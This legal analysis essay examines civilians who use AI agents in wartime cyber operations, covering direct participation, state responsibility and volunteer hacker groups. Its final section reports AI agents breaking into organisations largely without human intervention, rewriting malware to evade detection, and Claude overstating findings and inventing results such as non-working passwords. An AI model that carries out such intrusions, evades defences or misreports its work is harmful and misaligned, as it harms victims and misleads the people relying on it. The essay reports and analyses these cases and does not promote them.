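# Civilians who run AI agents for a state at war: loss of protection and state responsibility

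## The question and the law it turns on

Volunteer hackers are people outside the armed forces who conduct cyber operations for one side of an armed conflict. They have taken part in the wars between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Hamas, among others. Some work closely with a government, others have no contact with one, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Volunteers can now hand much of the work to an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The rules on civilians who take part in a war, and on states that use them, predate such agents.

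Suppose State A is at war with State B and their armies are fighting on the ground. A ministry of State A runs a public online channel in which it names targets in State B. A volunteer, who holds no post in State A's government or army, launches an AI agent from her home. The agent disrupts a hospital's booking system and a freight system that State B's army uses to move supplies. State A denies any involvement. The case leaves open whether the ministry ever named the hospital and how much of the agent's work the volunteer chose or checked herself, because the legal answer depends on each of these facts.

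This scenario raises three legal questions. May State B attack the volunteer, by cyber means or with a missile? Which rules bound her when she launched the agent? Is State A legally responsible for the harm?

State A may be legally responsible for the volunteer's hacking even if she is a civilian. Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, explains that hackers may fall outside a state's armed forces, and have none of a soldier's privileges, while the state is still responsible for what they do. These questions can have different answers because the rules serve different purposes. Permission to attack a person rests on military necessity, and Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, stress that it is not a punishment for crime. The rules on conduct protect the people an operation might harm.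 The law of state responsibility determines which state must stop a wrong and make reparation for it.

The Cyber Law Toolkit is a collection of invented cases with legal analysis, supported by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), NATO's cyber defence centre and four other institutions. In its Scenario 36, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight*, an online collective in one warring state floods the enemy's civil registry with traffic, then wipes its records, and also collects location data from soldiers' phones for a frontline unit. The analysts concluded that the members were all civilians and all bound by the law of war. Those who wiped the records could probably be lawfully attacked while doing so, but those who only joined the flood probably could not. The analysts found none of the operations attributable to the state, although its officials had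 praised the group and sometimes cooperated with it.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent chooses some or all of its own steps toward a goal. *The AI arms race*, by the campaign group ForcesWatch, describes agentic AI as a layer around generative AI that keeps working toward a goal with limited human supervision, whereas a chatbot waits for a prompt. An agent's operator is the person who configures and launches it. In the case above, the operator is the volunteer.

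How much the person decides matters more in law than how capable the model is. The volunteer might ask an AI model to write a script, read the result and run it against the freight system herself. The AI has then given her the kind of help a friend who can program might have given, and the choice of target is entirely hers. Or she might use an agent that proposes one step at a time and waits for her approval, so she would decide whether it enters the hospital's system. She might also give an agent a goal, such as disrupting State B's supplies, and leave it to run. The agent then looks for systems, chooses among them and acts, and she may learn only afterwards that it entered the hospital's system.

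There is no sharp line between these arrangements in practice. A person who approves two hundred steps in an hour without reading them has formally chosen every one, but she knows little more about the operation than someone who launched the agent and left it unattended.

### When the law of war applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed conflicts are fought. It applies only during an armed conflict, and only to acts connected with that conflict.

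The threshold for an armed conflict between states is low. The prevailing view, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 18*, is that any resort to armed force between two states is enough, however brief, though some scholars would require a certain intensity. An armed conflict can exist even if a government denies that it is at war. Lawyers disagree about whether cyber operations that only disrupt systems, with no physical force on either side, could start an armed conflict by themselves. This disagreement does not affect the volunteer's case, because State A and State B already have armies in the field.

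A state can also be in armed conflict with an organised armed group. This requires sustained violence and a group with a real structure, and cyber operations alone will rarely be intense enough. One volunteer running an AI agent is not an organised group, however much damage the agent does.

Within a war, an act's connection to the conflict decides whether IHL governs it. International criminal tribunals ask whether the conflict played a substantial part in the person's ability to commit the act, the decision to commit it, the manner of committing it or its purpose. Any one of the four is enough, although the tribunals have urged particular care when the accused is not a combatant. The volunteer easily meets this test, since she acted because of the war and to harm State B. A criminal gang that held the same freight company to ransom purely for money would fall outside IHL, and State B would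 have to deal with it under ordinary criminal law. The connection IHL requires is looser than the belligerent nexus in the ICRC's test for when a civilian loses protection from attack.

### Civilians, combatants and lawful targets

The core of IHL is the principle of distinction. Parties to a conflict must at all times tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

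Combatants are the members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff. Members of other organised groups are also combatants if their command is responsible to the state for their conduct. People outside the armed forces and these groups are civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attacker in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian.

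The enemy may attack a combatant, but if it captures her it must normally hold her as a prisoner of war, and it may not prosecute her for lawful acts of war. The enemy may not attack a civilian "unless and for such time as" she takes a direct part in hostilities, which the ICRC judges by a three-part test. But a civilian has no immunity from prosecution, so State B could prosecute the volunteer for breaking into the freight system even if IHL permitted the operation.

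Whether a person is a combatant or a civilian depends on organisation, not on how much harm they do. In *Scenario 18*, a group of civilian IT specialists become combatants when a state gives them uniforms, ranks and a place in the military hierarchy. A nationalist hacker group in the same scenario interferes with the enemy's military drones, two of which crash in a village and cause civilian casualties. The group's state denies any link to it. *Scenario 18* classes the group's members as civilians in the war between the two states. Rodenhäuser likewise doubts that a group that coordinates only through open channels, where anyone can take part, has the organisation that combatant status requires. A volunteer who follows a ministry's public channel is therefore a civilian.

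IHL binds her even though she is a civilian. Treaty drafters wrote many of its rules as flat prohibitions without specifying whom they bind, and courts have applied them to private people since the trials after the Second World War, when an American tribunal trying German industrialists called the laws of war "binding no less upon private individuals than upon government officials". This is beyond serious dispute for rules whose violation is a war crime. Rodenhäuser argues from the rules' wording and purpose, and from the views of states, that a wider set also binds private hackers. That argument is persuasive, since a ban on harming civilians would protect them poorly if any unaffiliated person could ignore it, but less case law supports it.

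IHL does not forbid hacking as such, nor does it forbid adult civilians to take part in hostilities, so the volunteer broke no rule of IHL merely by launching an agent against State B. Whether she broke one depends on what she directed the agent against and what she could foresee. A freight system is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage, which is plausible for one that carries an army's supplies. Hospitals have special protection, even against cyber operations too mild to count as attacks.

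### When a state answers for harm

A state is responsible for an action or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), generally known as the Articles on State Responsibility, sets out these conditions for a wrongful act. The Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, allowed no exception to the two conditions.

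Attribution in this sense means treating conduct as the state's own. Security analysts use the same word for working out from the evidence who carried out an operation (technical attribution). Even conclusive proof that the hospital disruption came from the volunteer's computer would not by itself show that it was State A's act.

The obligation that the state has breached must come from outside the law of state responsibility. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) separates "primary" rules, which lay down what states must do, from its own "secondary" rules, which cover what follows when a state fails to do it. For the volunteer's operation, most of the primary rules are those of IHL. Even if she acted on State A's orders throughout, State A did not breach IHL by disrupting the freight system if the system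 was a military objective and the operation respected the other rules of IHL. An operation directed at the hospital would be a breach, and the dispute would then be about whether that part of the agent's work was also State A's conduct.

The ministry is an organ of State A, so whatever it posts on its channel is State A's own act. If the volunteer had been a soldier, State A would be responsible for everything she did in that capacity, even against orders. For a private person, the Commission set a stricter condition in Article 8: she must have acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question. International courts disagree about how much control is enough. The stricter condition for private persons gives governments a reason to prefer volunteers, because a state can disown an operation that serves it if nobody can show that it was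 involved, or if its involvement falls short of the legal test.

Even if State A's parliament legalised hacking against State B, international law would still decide whether the result was wrongful. A state that gave no orders also has its own duty to take feasible measures against IHL violations by people under its authority.

### How much weight the texts carry

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind every state because every state has ratified them. Additional Protocol I binds only its parties, which do not include the United States or Israel, but many of its rules apply to all states as custom, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as law. One of these rules is that civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines direct participation.

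The ICRC tried to fill that gap in 2009 with its *Interpretive Guidance*, written after long consultations with experts. The Guidance is the ICRC's own view and is not binding. Courts, military manuals and UN bodies have drawn on it, but Greipl and colleagues, writing for the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, acknowledge that states and experts still dispute parts of it. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has argued that it favours civilian protection more than state practice supports. Much of the detailed legal writing on volunteer hackers also comes from ICRC lawyers, including Rodenhäuser, and starts from the ICRC's readings.

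The other main expert text is Schmitt (2013), *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which an international group of experts prepared under Schmitt's direction at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. The enlarged *Tallinn Manual 2.0* followed in 2017. The manual sets out how scholars think existing law applies to cyber operations, and it does not bind NATO or any state. The experts generally agreed with the ICRC's three-part test, which gives the test more support than either document could alone.

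They disagreed about which cyber operations count as attacks, as law professor Rain Liivoja recounts in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). All of them included operations that one would expect to injure people or physically damage objects. Most also included operations that force the victim to replace physical parts, and a minority would have included any operation that disables a system. The agent in State A's war disrupted a freight system and may not have physically damaged anything, so this disagreement affects which rules the volunteer had to follow.

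The Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty either. The Commission described them as a mixture of codification and "progressive development", meaning existing law and proposals for new law. At the United Nations in October 2025, the United Kingdom acknowledged in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) that states still differ over how far the Articles reflect custom. The American delegate, Thornton (2025), said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that certain articles go beyond custom, but accepted that states rely on many of them as an authoritative guide to attribution. Both governments opposed negotiating a convention, partly because they feared it would unsettle rules that already work. Other states want one, and the General Assembly will take the matter up again in 2028, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of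 States for internationally wrongful acts*. International courts cite the Articles more and more often, and few governments would reject the basic two-part structure.

None of these texts was written with AI agents in mind. Liivoja considers broad treaty reform in IHL unrealistic for now, which leaves the law to develop through military guidance, national legislation and the legal positions that states publish.

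## Volunteer hacking groups and their ties to states

An auxiliary is a private person or group that a state uses to support its own action without making them part of its official structure. If State A's ministry is using the volunteer in this way, she is its auxiliary. Disputes about real groups are usually over whether the state is using them in this way.

A military cyber unit is part of the state. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks by the hacking group Sandworm, which they described as part of the GRU. Volunteers can belong to such a unit too. In its 2026 study of Russia's cyber proxies, Chatham House, a London think tank, counts the Cyber Unit of the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer corps, as an organ of the Estonian state.

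Contractors work for a fee. Chatham House describes groups that build hacking capabilities to order for profit, in line with Russia's strategic aims. Ransomware gangs work for themselves, and although a gang's home government may decline to arrest its members as long as they rob foreigners, and may be pleased with the results, it has not used them. Protesters acting alone have no government behind them. Many of them use the name Anonymous, which anyone can adopt. *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine* (Väljataga, 2022) records a claim by Anonymous that it breached Russia's communications regulator in March 2022 and took more than 360,000 files.

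A government's ties to auxiliaries range from tolerating or encouraging their hacking to giving them targets, funding them or directing them. A group may have one of these ties without another. For example, a government can assign targets without paying anyone, or pay a group and let its leaders choose the victims. The evidence for these ties also varies. A minister's public appeal proves encouragement. An indictment contains allegations, which a court may never test if the suspects stay in Russia. Analysts infer other ties from patterns, such as the hours a group works. Even a proven tie does not settle whether the state is legally responsible.

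### Tolerated and encouraged hackers

Cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, during a political quarrel with Russia, and Georgia in 2008, during its war with Russia. Both seem to have come from loosely organised Russian civilians whom no state agency supervised. According to Väljataga, Russian police and intelligence services showed little willingness to investigate either wave. One can reasonably infer that the authorities tolerated the attacks, but their inaction could reflect indifference as easily as approval.

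Rodenhäuser also lists civilian hackers in Syria and in the conflicts between Armenia and Azerbaijan and between Israel and Iran. He judges that links to states are absent or unclear in most cases, including those of the groups active in the India–Pakistan and Israel–Hamas conflicts. The groups that prosecutors and researchers have described in detail are therefore unrepresentative, because they are mostly the ones for which somebody found evidence of a state tie.

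Some hackers also move between wars. In 2026 NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that had spent four years attacking Ukraine and its supporters, attacked Israeli websites during the fighting between Israel and Iran. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) reports that the hackers called this solidarity with Iran, which matched the Russian government's messaging. Flashpoint, a security firm whose research appears in Security Management's *Hacktivism Evolves from Digital Defacer into Asymmetric Warfare Threat Actor*, tracked a large amount of volunteer hacking around the Iran conflict that year. A pro-Russian group's attack on Israel is weak evidence of whether Iran was involved.

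Chatham House reports that Russia and Ukraine have both encouraged civilians to join their war by digital means. KillNet, a pro-Russian group, attacked banks, medical facilities and civilian airports. It also called for attacks on hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries, and carried some out. General encouragement of "patriotic hackers" does not show that any Russian agency knew of a particular KillNet attack or chose its target.

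In 2023 ICRC advisers published eight rules for civilian hackers, one of which forbids any cyber operation against medical facilities. KillNet told the BBC that it would follow them, and its leader translated them into Russian and circulated them on Telegram, where most of these groups organise. The IT Army of Ukraine also agreed to the rules, but other groups have not.

### The IT Army of Ukraine

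Ukraine's government recruited its volunteers publicly. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on Twitter, "We are creating an IT army." He pointed volunteers to a Telegram channel where the first task was already posted. Ukrainian officials went on to supply the group's targets, according to the military lawyer William Biggerstaff in the Lieber Institute's *The Status of Ukraine's "IT Army" Under the Law of Armed Conflict* (2023). Fedorov's announcement therefore proves that the government encouraged the volunteers. The first targets were also supplied publicly, but it is harder to say who chose the later ones.

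Anyone could subscribe, and subscriber counts are a poor measure of the group's strength. About 300,000 people had joined by March 2022. Biggerstaff put the figure at nearly 200,000 a little over a year later. But Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet that interviewed one of the group's members, reported that only 3,000 to 10,000 volunteers were active at a time and that a core team of about 50 ran the essential functions. One organiser recalled going without sleep in the first days to remove people who were flooding the chat with spam, probably on Russia's behalf.

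Most volunteers needed little skill. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *The IT Army of Ukraine*, about 90 per cent of the IT Army's operations were DDoS attacks, which flood a website or network with requests until it stops responding. Volunteers ran ready-made tools through cloud services. Ukrainian cybersecurity specialists had written the tools and kept them on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, in breach of its terms of use. Researchers cited in *The IT Army of Ukraine* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that Microsoft had banned the tools of pro-Russian groups but left most of the IT Army's available.

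The IT Army probably had a professional part behind its public channel. Soesanto (2022), in *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a study for ETH Zurich, described an in-house team that tried out increasingly complex operations against specific Russian targets. He thought the team likely consisted of Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel and likely formed a single hierarchy with the public volunteers. He also found that Ukrainian-owned IT companies, and individuals inside and outside the country, supported them by building tools and identifying new targets.

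If Soesanto was right, the thousands of people who ran the IT Army's tools at home were auxiliaries, while its in-house professionals were state personnel working under a volunteer label. The professionals' operations would then be Ukraine's own. However, he inferred who staffed the in-house team and did not present it as established.

Accounts of the government's day-to-day role also differ. Within weeks of the launch, Väljataga described the group as a cross between state-sponsored hacking and decentralised hacktivism, created and partly coordinated by the ministry. CEPA, another Washington think tank, described a force that worked with the defence ministry but was independent of the government. Euromaidan Press reported that people associated with the digital ministry joined the organisers as the group grew. These accounts fit a ministry that launched the group, helped to staff it and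 then largely left it to run itself, but they also fit closer control that outsiders have not seen. The IT Army was one of several digital bodies that the government set up after the invasion, according to *Ukraine's Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace* (2023), a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS. Another, the Internet Forces of Ukraine, worked on information warfare.

The group describes its mission as helping Ukraine win by "crippling aggressor economies" and blocking financial, infrastructure and government services. Volunteers took a video streaming service and a consumer electronics chain offline, and critics have complained of attacks on Russian banks and food delivery services. The volunteers also broke into the Kremlin's telephone directory, published the numbers and urged people to call and record the conversations.

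Other operations came closer to the fighting. Volunteers stole and published Russian soldiers' personal details, used facial recognition to identify those killed and notify their families, and reportedly helped repel Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine. Biggerstaff expected at least some of this work to count as taking a direct part in hostilities, though operations against purely commercial targets mostly would not.

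### Ukraine's plan to give its cyber volunteers legal status

By 2023 Ukraine was drafting a law to settle the IT Army's uncertain status by bringing its members into the reserve of the armed forces, which would have made them combatants.

The bill that reached parliament differs from the 2023 plan. Draft law No. 12349 would create Cyber Forces within the armed forces, with a civilian component of "cyber reservists". The Verkhovna Rada (2025), Ukraine's parliament, adopted it as a basis for further work on 9 October 2025, with 255 votes in favour, according to Ukrinform's *Parliament approves creation of Ukraine's military Cyber Forces*. The reservists would be civilian specialists who join temporarily for particular tasks, and they would not have to take military status, according to NV's *Ukraine moves to form Cyber Forces within Armed Forces* (2025). The bill could therefore leave many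 of its own recruits in the position the 2023 plan was supposed to clear up. A reserve of selected specialists also would not by itself change anything for someone who merely follows the IT Army's channel.

The draft law has moved slowly since the first vote. In January 2026 the staff of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine brought the military, the intelligence service and members of parliament together to speed up its adoption (*Coordination meeting to align positions on Draft Law of Ukraine No. 12349*, 2026). The General Staff announced in late February that the draft was ready for its second reading, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading* (2026). It was still waiting for that reading in mid-June. By then the plans included rewards of more than a million hryvnias for successful operations, according to SUD.UA's *The Armed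 Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026).

### NoName057(16) and the "patriotic game"

NoName057(16) first appeared in March 2022. It first attacked Ukrainian media and government websites, then targets in countries that support Ukraine. Like the IT Army, it relies on volunteers with little expertise, but it gives them even fewer decisions to make. A volunteer installs and starts a program called DDoSia. The group's administrators send the program a list of targets, and the volunteer's phone or computer attacks them automatically.

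NoName is a useful comparison for AI agents because its volunteers decide only whether to take part, and leave the choice of victim and how to carry out the attack to others. But those others are people, whereas an AI agent makes some of these choices itself.

The group pays its volunteers and runs the work as a game. By 2026 it was promoting the scheme as "Patriotic Online Games". *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reported this name. Participants earn an internal currency, dCoin, which they can exchange for cryptocurrency. Half a million successful requests in a day earn 50 dCoin, or about $1.20. Participants can earn more by recruiting others, and they rise through ranks from private to colonel and finally "General Dosi".

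Researchers led by Hadi Ghanbari at Aalto University in Finland found evidence on the dark web of much larger rewards, up to $1,200 for successful attacks, which they reported in *The blurring lines of hacktivism and crowdsourced cyber warfare* (*Journal of Information Technology Teaching Cases*, 2026). Ghanbari says in the university's *'Gamified' DDoS attacks wage psychological warfare against NATO states, finds study* that the group calls its members hacktivists but pays them the way cybercriminals pay theirs, a combination his team had not seen before. The $1,200 may be a top prize and the $1.20 a day routine pay. The security firm Recorded Future concluded in *Anatomy of DDoSia* that Russian nationalism, not money, drives the group, which is easier to believe of ordinary members on such low pay.

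In December 2025 the United States announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian, one for allegedly helping NoName and the other for allegedly helping a second group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn. She had been extradited to the United States earlier that year on the charges concerning the second group. In *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*, the US Department of Justice alleges that the Russian government backed both groups, including with money, and that NoName was a "state-sanctioned project". CISM, a Moscow organisation created by order of President Putin in 2018, officially monitors internet safety for young people, but it allegedly helped to run NoName. Its employees allegedly helped to develop DDoSia and built the server network behind it. Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases and was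 due to stand trial in February and April 2026.

Journalists have also linked NoName to CISM. Europol, the European Union's police agency, names two Russians, Mikhail Burlakov and Maxim Lupin, as NoName's main coordinators. The Polish-based outlet Vot Tak reviewed leaked records that list Lupin as CISM's general director and Burlakov as his deputy. Both deny involvement, and Burlakov said that European authorities had dragged "random people" into the case. Their job titles alone would be weak evidence, because employees of a state body can also hack in their own time. The allegation that CISM itself helped to run the project carries more weight, and a court would have to test it.

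Denmark's military intelligence service went further than the prosecutors and stated that the Russian state uses the group as a tool against the West. Its statement did not include the evidence. Recorded Future found that new targets arrive in two waves on weekdays, between 05:00 and 07:00 UTC and at around 11:00, which is morning and early afternoon in Moscow. This pattern suggests that somebody treats the work as a job, but it does not show who employs them.

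### The police operation of July 2025

Twelve countries took part in Operation Eastwood, a European police action against NoName in July 2025, according to *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) by Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Investigators estimated that the group had mobilised about 4,000 users and also had a network of hundreds of its own servers. Police disrupted more than 100 servers, and prosecutors issued seven arrest warrants, six of them German. Police also wrote to about 1,100 supporters and 17 administrators, warning that they could face prosecution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood* reports that officers searched 24 properties, questioned 13 people and made arrests in France and Spain. The Moscow Times also reports an arrest in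 Poland.

The men investigators regard as the leaders live in Russia, out of their reach. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* judged the operation highly disruptive "at least temporarily", but attacks resumed within days. Vot Tak and the technical experts of RKS.Global counted 56,231 attack commands to DDoSia in the eight months before the operation and 61,666 in the eight months after, a rise of about 10 per cent. Germany became a main target, and the hackers described the attacks there as revenge. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, was still urging local councils and infrastructure operators to strengthen their defences in *Pro-Russia hacktivist activity continues to target UK organisations*.

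The operation may have had a larger effect than the number of attacks shows. Leonid Yuldashev, a cybersecurity expert, told Vot Tak that such operations can expose a group's infrastructure, disrupt its finances and give police access to its internal communications. Those communications could help show who gives the orders. The warnings may also deter some ordinary participants, since the group's advertisements say recruits can learn hacking in 15 minutes but do not mention that DDoS attacks are a crime in Russia too.

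### Groups that prosecutors say a state directed

The American allegations about CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, or CARR, are stronger than those about NoName. Prosecutors say that the GRU "founded, funded, and directed" the group, which also went by the name Z-Pentest. Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which investigators associate with at least one GRU officer, told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. The same person's organisation allegedly paid for the group's subscriptions to criminal DDoS-for-hire services. At times CARR had more than 100 members, some of them minors, and over 75,000 followers on Telegram.

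Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* summarises the American position as being that the GRU set up CARR in early 2022 because it wanted a tool that nobody could trace back to it. The details that prosecutors have published support a narrower claim than "founded, funded, and directed". An officer who names kinds of victims exercises less control than one who orders a particular attack, and that difference matters in deciding whether an operation is legally attributable to the state.

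The US Treasury had already sanctioned two members in July 2024, naming Yuliya Pankratova as the group's leader and Denis Degtyarenko as a primary hacker. Sanctions, like indictments, show what a government believes and is prepared to act on. The Treasury does not have to prove its case in a criminal court before imposing them.

The Syrian Electronic Army, an older group, emerged in 2011 as protest against President Bashar al-Assad turned into civil war, and attacked his critics abroad. On 29 October 2026 a federal court in Virginia sentenced Ahmad Umar Agha to 42 months in prison for his central part in the hacking, after more than a decade on the run. Kovacs's *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US* (2026) identifies him as a member of the group. Prosecutors say that members of Assad's inner circle, including the commander of Syria's General Intelligence Directorate, organised and led the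 conspiracy (US Department of Justice, *Syrian Man Sentenced for Wide-Ranging Hacking Conspiracy*, 2026).

This is the only one of these cases with both a completed prosecution and an allegation that the state's highest leaders led the conspiracy. The sentence establishes Agha's guilt, but Syria was not on trial, so the account of who led the conspiracy remains the prosecutors' allegation. Agha was sentenced more than twelve years after the hacking ended in January 2014, by which time Assad had fallen from power.

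### What the operations achieved

Most of the volunteers' attacks were brief. A DDoS attack rarely causes lasting damage, because the target usually recovers once the traffic stops or its operators filter it out. NoName's attacks in Germany came in 14 waves and affected about 230 organisations, including arms factories and power suppliers, and some lasted for days. In Finland, the Aalto researchers counted 23 rounds against 129 organisations after January 2025. NoName claimed 1,530 successful operations between late October 2025 and mid-March 2026, and Vot Tak confirmed that at least some had taken websites offline. Poland's digital affairs ministry told Vot Tak that the real damage was limited and that such groups exaggerate their successes.

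Around Denmark's local elections in November 2025, NoName's attacks temporarily disrupted the websites of the government, political parties, municipalities, the police and railway operators. Most sites were soon back, and voting went ahead normally. But officials who feared something worse had installed backup generators, printed paper voter lists and bought camping lanterns for polling stations. Ghanbari argues that effects like these are the purpose, and that groups like NoName want people to lose confidence in their institutions. That is a plausible account of their aim, but counts of attacks cannot show whether they are achieving it, and the calm Danish election suggests that a prepared public may keep its confidence.

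The IT Army's results are harder to judge, because most of the figures come from people with a stake in them. Fedorov said Ukrainian cyber operations did $220 million in damage to Russia in 2025, according to 112.ua's *Ukraine's Cyber Forces Bill Stalls in Parliament*. That figure covers all Ukrainian cyber operators, not just the IT Army, and he cited it while pressing parliament to pass the Cyber Forces bill. A better-supported success came when the largest telecom and internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine went offline, and the Russian providers themselves acknowledged that "Ukrainian hacker groups" had done it.

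Prosecutors say that members of CARR tampered with public drinking water systems in several American states, damaging the controls and spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of water. They also accuse the group of attacking a meat processing plant in Los Angeles in November 2024, which spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and triggered an ammonia leak. In a joint advisory, the FBI and other American agencies described pro-Russian volunteers who look for industrial controls that their owners have left open to the internet with minimal security.

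The Syrian hackers did their greatest damage with information. Agha broke into about 47 organisations and hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. One of his actions caused a sudden fall in American share prices that temporarily wiped $136 billion off the value of companies in the Dow Jones index.

Volunteer groups can be effective without close ties to a state. Shortly before Russia's invasion, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, an independent group, encrypted most of the servers and workstations of Belarus's state railway to slow the movement of Russian troops. Väljataga reports that they stopped trains in Minsk, Orsha and Osipovichi, a more direct military effect than any she records for the IT Army. Rodenhäuser attributes such results as much to the victim's circumstances as to the attacker's skill: how exposed its systems are, how well it defends them and who depends on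 it. A hospital already overwhelmed with wounded can suffer badly from an attack that would barely disrupt it in peacetime.

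## What AI agents have done in hacking so far

AI agents can take over some of the choices that NoName's administrators make for their volunteers. Hackers have used such agents against companies and governments since at least September 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what users ask their models for. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed cases. Security firms and government agencies have added evidence from victims' systems.

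This evidence is incomplete because an AI company cannot see what hackers do with a competitor's model, or with one they run on their own computers. Anthropic also says that the cases it publishes are its most notable and not typical misuse, so they show what hackers have managed to do with agents but not how often they do it.

### State services

Anthropic detected the first of these campaigns in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without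 human intervention.

The group's system split each operation into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude working in parallel. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At times the system sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could type them.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent therefore measures a share of the labour and is weak evidence of who was in charge.

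Claude also overstated its findings and occasionally made up results, such as passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its output, which slowed them down. In November 2025, Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) links a later campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Anthropic judged the operators' methods and targets consistent with espionage for the Russian state. It identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

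The hackers used AI at every stage, from building lists of people to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software began to detect their malware, agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Scheduled jobs collected some victims' files without human involvement. But people chose each target, and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated routines.

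Groups linked to China have also used ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026 that uses AI to test computer systems for weaknesses. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports findings by Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state, had agents try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike tied the same tool to Vapor Panda, a group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of these organisations. Targeting foreign ministries suggests espionage, but a group's location does not establish that it works for the government.

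### Criminals

Some criminals have given agents more freedom than the state-linked groups did. In its September report, Anthropic describes several operators it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

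These operators typically gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let it work out how to achieve it. They often did not understand the systems they were stealing from, but they chose the goal and decided how to make money from the results. An operator like this knows roughly whom she is attacking but may not know which systems her agent has entered.

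Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker set the scope for each target, and some of the AI agents then ran attacks without supervision. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

Google's investigators found a similar division of labour between a person and AI agents in the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that a hacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a set of agents from an ordinary AI coding assistant and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, solving technical problems along the way without an operator. SecurityWeek names the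 group as TeamPCP.

### Attacks without a known operator

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' system combined several agents and AI models, some running on local machines. It looked for weaknesses in widely used software, wrote code to exploit them and carried out the attacks without a human in the loop. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Comments in the code led Google to infer that the hackers spoke Russian, but it named neither a group nor a state.

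According to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, Google called hackers' adoption of such systems a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed". But The Hacker News wrote in December that people had chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the campaigns documented so far. The two accounts are partly compatible. Somebody built the French campaign's system, decided what it was for and started it. One of its files contains instructions for the user on where to enter the access keys the system needs. Google claims that nobody took part in the intrusions after that.

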